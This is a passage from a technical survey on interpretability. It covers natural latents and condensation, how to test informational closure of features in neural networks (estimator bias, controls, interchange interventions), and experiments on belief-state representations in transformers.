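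Natural latents are still closely related to causal states. Let the two parts be the past and the future of a process. The past determines the causal state, which always mediates between the two because it contains everything in the past that bears on the future. But the causal state may not be redundant, because the future might not reveal which causal state the process was in. If the past and future have a natural latent, it must be the causal state. The natural latent is a function of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does, so it determines the causal state. The causal state also determines the natural latent, because it is a mediator.

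In the Even process, the future reveals the state. The process is in the even state if the number of 1s before the next 0 is even, and in the odd state otherwise. The causal state is therefore an exact natural latent. For U on its own, the causal state is the present value, and the future leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. Optimal prediction needs that value, but the translation theorem doesn't apply to it.

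The same construction works in space, by grouping arrangements that give the same probabilities for each part given all the others. For a typical set of probabilities with no special structure, no two arrangements share a group. The grouping then returns the full arrangement, which is not redundant, and there is no useful natural latent.

### Condensation

A single natural latent captures only what all the parts share. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat proposed *condensation*, a theory that allows many latents, each tied to its own selection of observations. A set of latents must reproduce every observation, and Eisenstat scores it by how much one must read from it to answer questions about any selection of observations.

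Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as cat or dog, with equal probability. The three words contain four bits of information: one for the topic and one for each choice of word. Someone asks about the first two words, and must read every latent that concerns either of them:

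| Latents | Bits read |
|---|---|
| Each word stored separately, with its topic | 4 |
| Topic stored once for all three words, plus each choice | 3 |
| Topic stored for words 2 and 3 only, and again with word 1 | 4 |

The first two words contain three bits, so no arrangement could do better than the middle one, which is just as efficient for every other question. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a *perfect condensation*. The topic here is also an exact natural latent, because any one word reveals it.

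The score for a question is the sum of the entropies of all latents that concern any of its observations, each conditioned on the latents with a wider scope. This score is never less than the entropy of the observations. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, explain that in a perfect condensation, every latent can be recovered from any one observation it concerns, and the latents satisfy certain independence conditions. They illustrate the theory with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. The useful latents include the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and a shape common to all the clusters. A single latent over all 36 points would miss this hierarchy, because the points in one cluster give little information about the centres of the others.

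Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies to any two perfect condensations of the same observations. For each selection of observations, each condensation has a bundle of latents that concern the whole selection, including latents that also concern other observations. The theorem establishes that each condensation's bundle is a function of the other's. Individual latents need not match, because the two condensations may distribute the information differently within a bundle. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement of natural latents is a special case.

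*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that when scores are nearly perfect, the conditions behind agreement hold approximately. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) expects the two learners' latents to match one to one if the latents' scopes are clearly distinct and the conditions nearly hold. Otherwise, it may take a few of one learner's latents to determine a single latent of the other.

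Eisenstat's example is a random walk, which moves up or down by one at each step. One learner might describe the walk by its position at a middle time, then at a time within each half, and so on. Another might choose slightly different times. The two descriptions would then have no variables in common, but a few nearby positions in one would determine each position in the other quite well. Eisenstat asks whether something similar holds for the critical Ising model, where it would relate the block variables of two renormalisation schemes. This is an open problem, and we would learn much more from a solution than from the agreement on exponents.

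Kirchner also scored features extracted from small language models by a sparse autoencoder and by a simpler method that finds the directions of greatest variation. The autoencoder's features scored better when the shared information consisted of rare yes-or-no facts, while the simpler method's features scored better when it was a choice among 50 words. This suggests that the best features depend on the kind of information. Kirchner did not test whether two sets of features that both score well agree with each other, which is what the theorem is about.

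Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, observes that condensation and natural latents both assume that agents share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive further agreement from them. These shared variables play much the same role as a shared target does for closure. If the given variables are U and V, the perfect condensation stores each separately. If they are U and whether U equals V, it stores those two instead, and V is no longer a separate concept.

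## What a closure test on a neural network must specify

A closure gap is measured for a particular process, and a trained network takes part in at least five. A feature might predict its own future as the world changes, as observations arrive, as the network reads from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next, as activity passes from layer to layer, or as training changes the weights. A closure test must specify which of these processes it covers, because the same feature can pass for one and fail for another.

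For example, the hidden state of the coin chain holds the present toss and the next one. Suppose a network receives the tosses in order and one of its units, the feature, encodes the present toss.

| Process | Micro state | One tick | Gap for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| World or simulator | Present toss and next toss | A new toss | 1 bit |
| Observations | Tosses so far | A new toss | 0 |
| Activations across positions | Activity after reading a toss | The next toss read | 0 |
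| Activations across layers | Activity in one layer | The next layer | Up to 1 bit |
| Weights across training | All the weights | One update | Depends on memory |

In the world, the hidden state determines the next toss, but the feature's past can't predict it. The network's activity depends only on the tosses so far, which carry no information about the next one, so the gap is zero for the observations and for the activations across positions. For the layers, suppose that the first layer also has a unit for the previous toss, and that the second layer reuses the feature's unit to indicate whether the two tosses match. The first layer's full activity determines the answer, but given the feature alone, both answers are equally likely, so the gap is 1 bit.

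A closure test on training needs a feature of the weights, such as how strongly the unit responds to a toss of A. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a response that is the product of two weights, a and w, with a target of 2. Weights of 1 and 1 give a response of 1, and so do weights of 2 and 1/2. But the response starts to grow at a rate of 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, because the rate is proportional to a² + w². Predicting the next response therefore requires the previous response as well as the present one, since the change between them determines a² + w².

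The same paper has a larger example, with 240 hidden neurons, 720 parameters and three training inputs. Fifteen averages over the neurons follow a closed set of equations and predict the outputs on the training inputs with errors of about 10⁻¹³, as long as no neuron switches on or off for any of those inputs. These averages need not determine the outputs on other inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a family of such networks, a smooth summary that determines the output for *every* input needs at least two numbers per neuron, or 480 here.

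### Choices before the data

Once we have named the process, the test has five steps. We choose the micro variables and the feature map, then the time step and the horizon. Next we estimate the closure gap on data not used to build the features, measure how much the features predict and how far they compress, and finally intervene.

The result can depend on which micro variables are chosen. Each layer of a transformer draws on earlier positions as well as the present one, so the activity at a single position is not the layer's full state. Leaving variables out of the micro state can lower the gap but never raise it, so a feature might pass when the micro state is one position's activity and fail when it is the whole layer's.

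A closure test must also specify how much of the network's input both predictors may use. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, call informationally closed features *dynamically independent*, and allow for an environment whose past both predictors may use. The input can serve as this environment, but if both predictors are given every token so far, every feature passes, because the network computes its activity from those tokens and so the activity adds no information. It is more informative to give both predictors only the *next* token from the input. The test is then whether the present features predict the next features as well as the full present activity does.

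The obvious time steps are one token, one layer and one training update. Layers are awkward because each has its own weights, so each transition needs a separate estimate and results for stationary processes don't apply. The prediction horizon matters less for exact closure. In a stationary process, if both predictors use their whole past, the gap between them over L steps is at most L times the one-step gap, so if the one-step gap is zero, the gap is zero over any horizon. A small positive gap could still add up over a long horizon.

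### Two opposite errors

Suppose we sort a network's activity into 1,000 clusters, each with one of ten feature values, and record 100,000 transitions. To get the simplest estimate of the one-step gap, the *plug-in* estimate, we count how often each cluster leads to each feature value and put the frequencies into H(Z′|Z) − H(Z′|X). Even under exact closure, where the true gap is zero, chance makes the frequencies differ between clusters with the same feature value, and those differences make the estimate positive.

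The size of this error follows from a theorem that Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, prove for *transfer entropy*, the information that one process's past adds about another's next value. If the true value is zero and there are many observations, n, then 2n times the estimate follows a chi-squared distribution. Its mean is the number of extra parameters in the larger model. Here the micro model has nine free probabilities for each of 1,000 clusters, and the macro model has nine for each of ten feature values. The average estimate is therefore

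(1,000 − 10)(10 − 1) / (2 × 100,000) ≈ 0.045 nats,

or about 0.064 bits. The standard deviation is only about 0.0007 nats, so repeating the experiment would give nearly the same wrong answer each time.

Longer histories make this much worse. For the million possible pairs of successive clusters, the formula gives about 45 nats, although the entropy of a ten-valued feature can't exceed 2.3 nats. Neither the formula nor the estimate is valid at that point.

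Scoring on held-out data stops overfitting from favouring the micro model, but it biases the comparison against that model. If we fit both models to half of the transitions and score them on the rest, the micro model's 8,910 extra parameters make its predictions worse by about 8,910/(2 × 50,000), or 0.089 nats. If the real gap is smaller than that, the estimated gap will be negative on average.

A predictor that is too simple can miss even a large gap. In the two-layer example, the second layer encodes whether two tosses match. Neither toss alone helps predict this, so a logistic regression on the two units would do no better than guessing, and the estimated gap would be zero instead of 1 bit. Too little memory on the macro side produces an apparent gap where there is none. It therefore makes sense to try several predictors on each side and to check the procedure on an artificial process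 with a known gap.

Researchers also need to report the gap alongside how much the features predict and how much they discard, because features that are constant or pure noise are closed too. There is no general rule for how small the gap must be.

### Clusters and continuous activity

Clustering changes what the test measures as well as the estimate. Coarser clusters for the micro state can only hide a gap, but coarser values for the feature can create one. Suppose a unit's activity at each tick is 0.9 times its previous value plus independent Gaussian noise. The activity is closed, but its sign is not, because activity near zero is much more likely to change sign than activity far from zero. Given the present sign, the exact present activity adds about 0.14 bits of information about the next sign.

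Finer clusters don't necessarily make a closure test more reliable, and a result that holds at only one resolution deserves little confidence. Thomas Schreiber, who introduced transfer entropy, notes in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) that the entropies of a continuous system depend on how we divide it up and generally grow without limit as the cells shrink. Barnett and Bossomaier warn that simple binning can give large errors, and that the estimates may not approach the right value steadily.

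Barnett and Seth avoid clusters by fitting a linear model to the micro variables and looking for features that are weighted sums of them. They forecast the features from their own past and again from the whole micro past, and compare the errors:

F = ln(|Σ_own| / |Σ_full|).

Each determinant measures the overall size of the forecast errors, and for a single feature it is their variance. If the variance is 1.2 when forecasting from the feature's own past and 1.0 when forecasting from the full past, F is about 0.18. With Gaussian noise, the gap is half that, or 0.09 nats. Rescaling the features or mixing them reversibly leaves F unchanged, which helps when two networks might represent the same information in different directions.

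The method can also search for features instead of testing given ones. In a nine-variable model with a memory of seven time steps, Barnett and Seth ran 100 searches for each number of features. They found one exactly independent pair and one exactly independent set of six features, which contained the pair.

Barnett and Seth expect linear systems with a memory of one tick to have exactly independent features of every size, so passing the closure test is weak evidence there. In the two-variable system that illustrated Mori–Zwanzig memory, predicting x alone requires memory, but x + 1.19y is an independent feature because it shrinks to about 0.84 of its value at every tick, whatever x and y are separately. Exact independence is exceptional in systems with longer memory. Barnett and Seth suggest inferring independence when a significance test detects no dependence, but with little data such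 a test would accept almost any feature, so a confidence interval for the gap is safer.

Layers raise another difficulty, because each layer normally determines the next without randomness, which makes transfer entropy diverge for continuous variables. Adding a little noise avoids this, but the answer depends on how much is added. Suppose a feature's next value is the sum of a part that its own past determines and 0.1 times a hidden Gaussian variable with variance 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a gap of 0.35 nats, while a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 2.3 nats. Barnett and Seth also offer a definition without noise for smooth motion in continuous time, but it requires the feature to follow a rule of its own exactly and doesn't measure how close a feature comes to doing so.

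### From observation to intervention

A gap of zero describes only the states that the network visited. Suppose the network stores a fact in two units that always agree on ordinary inputs, and the next layer reads only the second. A feature that reads the first unit will predict its own value in the next layer perfectly. But the prediction fails if the first unit alone is changed, because the next layer doesn't respond. It would also fail on new data where the two units disagree.

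Changing the data affects the five processes differently. Fixed weights determine the transitions across layers, so new data change only which states occur. Across positions, the next token comes from the text, so new text can also change the transition probabilities.

In real networks, a group of components can show statistical structure yet fail an intervention test. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) looks for groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. It uses "closure" for a different test, which disables a group to see whether performance suffers. One group in the language model OLMoE-1B-7B matched a statistical pattern about three standard deviations better than random groupings did, but disabling it improved the model's predictions.

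*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general framework, also called causal abstraction, for testing neural networks by intervention. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm and an *alignment*, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network and translates that part's activity into the variable's value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

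In one example from Geiger and colleagues, the task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both unmatched. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, it outputs "false", because only the first pair matches. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, whose last two shapes are both triangles, and copies the activity aligned with the second pair into the first run. If the alignment is right, the network's output changes to "true". This is an *interchange intervention*, and the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 swaps for each pair. A network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand agreed with the algorithm on all of them. In a trained network, inspecting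 the weights did not reveal the algorithm, but learning a rotation of the activity did.

To test closure in this way, we can use the feature's transition law as the algorithm. If we keep the feature and replace the rest of the activity, the feature's future should stay the same. If we replace only the feature, its future should change as the law predicts. Each swap must be partial, because copying the *entire* state from another run would just reproduce that run. The network with two copies of a fact fails both tests.

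These tests also need to limit which alignment maps are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can align any network with any algorithm. In its experiments, such maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. Linear maps avoid this problem but can miss information that a network stores non-linearly.

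### Controls

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests small transformers on sequences from sources with four known hidden states. It clusters the transformers' activity on 60% of the sequences set aside for analysis, fixes the clusters, and measures the transitions between them on an untouched 20%. It compares the results with four controls that any closure test could use.

The first shuffles the feature's labels. This needs care in a closure test, because randomly ordered labels are noise and have no gap. They should fail on prediction instead. To check the gap itself, we can shuffle the micro states among moments with the same feature value, which keeps the feature's own transitions but destroys any extra information in the micro state. With the 1,000 clusters above, the plug-in estimate would still be about 0.045 nats, so only the excess over that figure would count as evidence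 of a gap.

An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much structure comes from the inputs and the architecture itself. This control can change the conclusion. On Abdullah X's easiest sequences, the error in the recovered transitions was almost the same for trained networks (0.114) as for untrained ones (0.120).

The third control applies the same analysis to the last few inputs instead of the network's activity. If four recent tokens do as well as the features, the features may be only a record of those tokens. They would be just as closed, but the result would undermine the claim that the network had built a more useful state than the tokens themselves.

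Random features with the same number of values, and preferably the same frequencies, show how easy the test is to pass. If their gaps are as small as those of the learned features, the process may have little left to predict at the chosen time step. Learned features should therefore do better than random ones on both the gap and prediction.

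## Closure and predictive states in trained networks: the experiments

An experiment on a trained network can establish three things about a predictive state, such as a belief about what is hidden: that the state can be read out of the network's activity, that its transitions are closed, meaning that the rest of the activity doesn't help predict the state's next value, and that the network uses the state to produce its output. The experiments on belief states mostly concern read-out and use, so closure usually has to be inferred.

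### Reading out beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from sources with known hidden states. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states, A, B and C, each with a matching letter. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then produces the letter of the state it is now in 85% of the time. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should be 85% sure that the source is in state A. A second A raises this to 97%. If the second letter is B, the probabilities become 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C. The beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal when plotted in a triangle.

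The transformers had four layers, took ten letters at a time as input, and were trained only to predict the next letter. Their *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output, had 64 numbers at each position. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for weighted sums of these numbers that matched the three probabilities, and the fractal appeared. It became sharper during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal collapsed to a point.

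A network that represented only its next prediction would pass the Mess3 test, because the next-letter probabilities determine the belief. A second source, RRXOR, avoids this problem. It produces two fair coin tosses and then a symbol that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. After the first toss, the next symbol is a fair toss whatever came before, but the one after that depends on both tosses. A good predictor therefore has to retain the result of the first toss, even though it doesn't affect the next prediction. The distances between beliefs in the network's activity closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed the distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

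These results are about read-out, and Shai and colleagues say that they did not directly test whether the network updates its beliefs. An exact read-out would still be closed in one sense because, as with causal states, the present belief and the next symbol determine the next belief. If the read-out is only nearly exact, the rest of the network's activity might predict its errors.

Even a closed read-out would not show that the network computes each belief from the one before. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found a different calculation in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Attention starts from the long-run probabilities and adds a separate correction for each letter seen so far. The correction shrinks by a constant factor with each step back in the sequence. If we apply this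 sum to the Mess3 source above, two As in a row give state A a "probability" of 1.29 instead of the correct 0.97. The rest of the layer then turns such sums into something close to the true beliefs.

In a network like this, the beliefs at successive positions follow Bayes's rule, even though the network computes each one afresh from the letters. Changing the finished belief at one position would not affect the belief at the next, because attention in a single layer reads the incoming letters and not the finished beliefs.

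### Separate beliefs for separate parts

If a source consists of independent parts, an observer can keep a separate belief about each part without losing information. For two parts with three hidden states each, separate beliefs take four numbers, while a joint belief about all nine combinations takes eight. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers strongly tend to learn separate beliefs, even when they have plenty of room for the joint one. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in activity. Early in training, this fell below the number that separate beliefs require, and the network came to represent the different parts in perpendicular directions.

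This finding is encouraging for closure, because a belief about an independent part can be updated without the beliefs about the others. But the study measured only where the beliefs were and how many dimensions they took up, not how well each one predicted its own later values.

An observer can also hold separate beliefs about parts that influence one another, as long as it sees everything that passes between them. In *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), two simulated agents respond to each other's outputs, and a transformer learns to predict the whole exchange. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about both agents with R² of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence, which moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This is good evidence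 that the network uses these beliefs, although the replacement did not work well for every pair of agents they tried.

The saving from keeping separate beliefs, rather than a joint one, grows quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the telephone game in which agents pass messages around a ring, separate beliefs about three agents take 24 numbers, while a joint belief takes 728. With three to five agents, the networks' activity occupied as many dimensions as separate beliefs require, give or take one.

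Ehrlich and colleagues also hid one agent's outputs from the network. In one family of processes, the ideal belief needs 8 dimensions when everything is visible but about 22 when either agent's outputs are hidden. Trained networks needed 16 dimensions on average to capture 95% of their activity in the first case and 27 in the second, and the number went up in all ten comparisons. A less detailed record therefore required a more complicated predictor, as it did for the three-state chain whose coarse record had infinitely many causal states. (That comparison measured memory in bits, and a count of dimensions is not the same thing.)

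### Changing a belief and checking Bayes's rule

If a network uses a belief, changing the belief should alter every prediction that depends on it, and by the right amounts. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested this in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, using 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The training sequences consisted of three-symbol groups, each with a parent and two children in random order. Each symbol had a positive and a negative form. Each child matched its parent's form with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three sets of symbols the group came from.

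If each child matches its parent with probability 0.8, one positive child makes the parent 80% likely to be positive, and two make it 94% likely. For one of the sets, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the networks to predict the parent after both children. The networks still inferred it far better than chance, but they were underconfident when the two children agreed. After attention, the activity encoded only the direction of the evidence. A later rescaling step strengthened the prediction when two children had appeared, but less so in the withheld cases.

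The researchers then pushed the activity along the direction that carried this evidence. If the parent becomes 80% likely to be positive, the child that has not yet appeared should become 68% likely to be positive, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two predictions moved together very nearly as Bayes's rule requires. This is stronger evidence of use than a single changed answer, because one intervention had to shift two different probabilities by the right amounts. The experiment doesn't test closure, however, because the belief starts again with every group of three and the researchers did not measure whether other activity could predict how it would change.

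### Markovian Circuit Tracing

Abdullah X's study comes closer to testing closure because it looks at transitions. It first appeared in May 2026, but the results here are from an October revision that replaced the original design and main findings. Abdullah X trained two-layer transformers on sources with four hidden states and six symbols. The sources all had the same transition matrix between hidden states but differed in how clearly the symbols revealed those states. For example, the first state produced its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy condition, 45% in the medium and 24% in the hard. Each condition had five networks.

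Abdullah X used labelled data to match each of four clusters of activity to a hidden state, and counted how often one cluster followed another. The error is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each row of the recovered transition probabilities and the true row. This divergence is the average extra penalty, on a logarithmic score, for predicting with the recovered probabilities instead of the true ones. An error of zero would mean that the clusters had exactly the same transition probabilities as the hidden states.

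| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Gain from knowing the last cluster (nats) | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.0004 |
| Further gain from the cluster before it (nats) | 0.011 | 0.005 | None |
| Extra effect of swapping in a different state | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |

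In the easy condition, trained networks do clearly better than shuffled labels, but only about 0.006 better than untrained networks, which is well within the variation between networks. This is probably because even random weights pass on traces of the recent symbols. A symbol usually reveals the state in this condition, so clustering those traces roughly sorts the states as well. The transitions are present in the activity, but their presence is not evidence that training created them. In the medium condition, where a symbol is a poorer guide to the state, training reduced the error in all five networks, by 0.049 on average.

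The same problem affects the beliefs. Linear read-outs from trained networks were not reliably better than read-outs from untrained ones, and read-outs from just the last four symbols were better than either. In the medium condition, their error was 0.011, against 0.025 for the trained network. But when Abdullah X clustered those four symbols, the transition errors were very large, at about 1.03 in the easy condition and 0.96 in the medium one. Since the read-outs show that the four symbols contain the relevant information, the clustering must have failed to find it. Beating this clustering control is therefore weak evidence about what the network has added.

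The memory-order test measures how far back one must look to predict the next cluster. In the easy condition, knowing the last cluster improved the prediction by 0.104 nats, and knowing the one before it added only 0.011. The clusters are therefore close to a Markov chain, though not exactly one. As with the coin chain, the closure gap is still unknown, because the test compares the clusters only with their own past, not with the full activity.

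A transition error above zero is not a sign of a gap either. In the easy condition, even an ideal observer can identify the hidden state only 56% of the time before a symbol appears, so no clustering of the network's activity could follow the hidden states exactly. The network's own states might still be closed, even if their transitions differ from those of the hidden states.

In the swap test, Abdullah X replaced the activity at one position with activity recorded from another sequence. In the easy condition, this changed the output by 0.009 if the replacement came from the same cluster and by 0.236 if it came from a different one. The clusters therefore group activity with much the same effect on the output. A second intervention replaced the activity with the average for a chosen cluster. In the easy condition, this cut the error relative to the chosen state's true symbol probabilities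 from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average for the wrong cluster raised it to 0.938. In the hard condition, the averages for the right and wrong clusters did equally well.

The easy and medium conditions are thus good evidence that the clusters matter to the output at that position. I put much less weight on the hard condition because of the rule for stopping training. Abdullah X stopped once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the ideal predictor's. But the published probabilities imply that even knowing the hidden state would improve on a fixed table of symbol frequencies by only about 0.019 nats. A network could therefore have met the target by predicting from symbol frequencies alone, and the networks' loss was on average 0.019 nats above the ideal predictor's. The failure to find states in the hard condition may mean only that these networks had learned almost nothing beyond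 the symbol frequencies.

### Maps for actions

A network that tracks a changing world might have a fixed internal rule for each action that turns its state before the action into its state afterwards. Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, looked for such rules in Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 36 layers. The prompts described containers that were empty or held one of four colours, and each action emptied a container or filled it with a colour. Yang recorded the activity at the last token of the prompt before and after each action, and fitted an *affine map* (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant) for each action.

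If h is the activity before the action, h′ the activity after it and A the fitted map, the error is

‖A(h) − h′‖ / ‖h′ − h‖.

The score is the distance between the activity the map predicts and the actual activity, divided by the distance the activity moved. A perfect map scores 0, and a map that predicts no change scores 1. Yang set a pass mark of 0.5 and tested the maps on containers not used to fit them. The two-action column gives the score for applying the map for one action and then the map for another.

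| Layer | Error, one action | Error, two actions | Effect of changing the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 28 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 2.33 |
| 36 | 0.55 | Not tested | 4.41 |

The last column shows how far replacing the activity shifted the model's answer towards a different state, minus the shift from a control replacement. It is measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the early layers, the maps predicted single actions fairly well, but changing the activity there had no detectable effect on the answer. At layer 28 the activity did affect the answer, and a simple classifier could read the container's state from it 83% of the time, but the maps did not combine properly. A single map fitted directly to pairs of actions had an error of only 0.44, so affine maps can describe two actions. Applying only the second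 action's map gave a lower error (0.69) than applying both, since filling a container with a new colour overwrites the old one.

Yang also trained networks from scratch to follow the order of five objects as pairs changed places. There are 120 possible orders and ten possible exchanges. All six of the medium and large networks learned the task and held a readable state, but maps fitted to some orders failed on the others. Relative to the overall variation in the activity, the average error was about 1.08 for the medium networks and 1.00 for the large ones. No network developed maps that worked for every order within the training budget of 33.55 million examples, though longer training might have changed this.

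Yang checked the method on artificial activity with exact affine maps, where the error was about 0.00000003. When Yang rotated the coordinates of this activity for the held-out cases only, the state remained perfectly readable, but the one-action error rose to as much as 0.81. Read-out therefore doesn't guarantee closure, because information can be present everywhere without a single rule that describes how it changes. Smoothly bending all the activity raised the error only to about 0.01, so a map can score well without being exactly right.

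The error measure divides by the distance moved, which makes small changes look harder to predict than large ones. At layer 4, the activity varied almost entirely along one direction, which may be why the maps did so well there. The result at layer 28 depended on how much data Yang used for the fit. With the original training data, only 4 of 15 combinations of action and dataset passed. Adding the validation data raised that to 14, but the maps still failed to combine.

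Most importantly, a failed affine map does not necessarily mean there is a closure gap, because closed features may follow any rule. An affine map can fail because the true rule is curved, or because the network stores part of the state at other tokens. Yang makes no claim about such rules. The experiment tests whether transitions follow a particular simple kind of rule that transfers to new cases. This is stricter than closure, which allows any rule, but also looser, because a map can pass the mark of 0.5 and still leave a large gap.

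### Training that favours features that predict one another

Some networks learn by predicting their own features. In a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, an encoder turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and a predictor uses the current list to forecast the next one. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same list, so training also forces the lists to stay varied.

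Which features will such a network keep? Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that we can't answer this one feature at a time. A traffic light that changes at random is impossible to predict, but it helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop. They prove that, under their assumptions, ideal training chooses the set of features whose present values give the most information about their own next values, among all sets with a fixed entropy. With X for the present observation, Z for the present features and Z′ for the next ones, it maximises

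I(Z; Z′) = H(Z′) − H(Z′|Z).

Since H(Z′) is fixed, this is the same as minimising

H(Z′|Z) = H(Z′|X) + I(X; Z′|Z).

H(Z′|X) is the uncertainty about Z′ that remains after seeing the whole observation. The other term, which Levy and colleagues call *predictive leakage*, is exactly the one-step information gap. JEPA training therefore creates a direct incentive for nearly closed features, which we can't say of most training objectives.

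But the objective is the sum of the gap and the unavoidable uncertainty, so minimising it can select a feature that isn't closed. In the examples from the discussion of shared abstractions, the bit V, which flips with probability 0.2, has no gap but 0.722 bits of unavoidable uncertainty. The shared bias of the 100 coins has a gap of 0.469 bits but no unavoidable uncertainty, because the first coin determines the next bias. Both features have an entropy of 1 bit. If a network could keep only one, minimising the objective would select the bias, although only V is closed.

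Levy and colleagues tested their account on collages of small photographs, using networks whose features were limited to three numbers. In one experiment, each collage had two photographs and a red or green light. At each step, only one photograph changed. With probability q the light determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random, so with q = 0.8 the light was a correct guide 90% of the time. The light's next colour was always random, with red and green equally likely. As q increased, classifiers could identify the light's colour from the features more accurately, as the theory predicts.

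In another experiment there were two pairs of photographs, and photographs could be copied within a pair but not between pairs. When the researchers made copying more reliable in one pair, the network represented that pair better and the other pair worse, although nothing about the other pair had changed. Rewarding the network for reconstructing one photograph could also improve its representation of that photograph's partner, at the expense of the other pair. (This last result comes from a single training run for each setting.)

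These experiments support the claim that features compete as sets. They measure how accurately a classifier can read each feature, not how much the full observation adds to a prediction of the next features, so they do not test closure as defined here. The second quantity could be calculated for the same collages, since the researchers know all the probabilities. A full test would also have to include the features' earlier values as inputs to the prediction.

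### From small sources to large models

For small synthetic sources, researchers know the right beliefs and can check a method against them, but the results may apply only to networks trained solely on such sources. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this concern by giving six open language models, without further training, sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 synthetic sources. The models' predictions mostly stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 symbols.

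Linear read-outs from the last 5,000 positions recovered the ideal beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. Shuffling the beliefs removed the fit. In two of the four families of sources, the models' activity also predicted the beliefs more accurately than the true next-symbol probabilities did, so the models were representing more than their next prediction. When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief at the last ten positions in the later layers, the models' predictions matched it about as accurately as the unmodified models' predictions matched the original belief. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect.

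This is strong evidence of read-out and use in models in practical use, but the read-out results call for some caution. In the main example, Qwen3.5-9B, the regression used 4,096 input numbers per position and only 1,000 training positions. Sequences with almost no long-range structure also gave surprisingly good fits for most families, which suggests that some of the accuracy comes from recent symbols alone, much as it did for Abdullah X's untrained networks. Balcells and colleagues chose their sources for low entropy and distinctive geometry, and they found no advantage over short-range structure for some other settings of the same sources.

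For closure, the important part of a belief is what it implies beyond the next symbol. Balcells and colleagues could change this part without altering the model's prediction of the next symbol, and could detect the change in later layers. Whether the change affects the model's predictions at later positions remains unresolved.

Ordinary text is harder to test because nobody knows what the right beliefs are. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like beliefs, with a corner for each hidden possibility, and found 13 candidates. Position between the corners predicted significantly better than any single feature in three candidates for activity near a corner, and in four for activity further inside. The study calls this evidence preliminary, and the evidence concerns only read-out.

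Large models also differ from the small ones in whether they have room for an exact belief. A network with 64 numbers at each position has enough room for a belief about three hidden states, and an exact belief is automatically closed given the next symbol. Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief about natural language would need more dimensions than a model has, so a large model must compress it. The compressed belief may discard something that its own next value depends on. We therefore can't judge from success on small sources whether a large model's features are closed, even if that success shows that the model represents beliefs whenever it has room for them.

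One could test closure directly in Balcells and colleagues' set-up by predicting the next belief from the present read-out and the next symbol, then checking whether adding the full present activity improves the prediction. The full activity has thousands of numbers, so this would take far more than 5,000 positions. The same comparison would work on ordinary text, with any chosen set of features, because measuring a closure gap doesn't require knowing the true hidden states.

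## Agreement between different learners: how much closure explains

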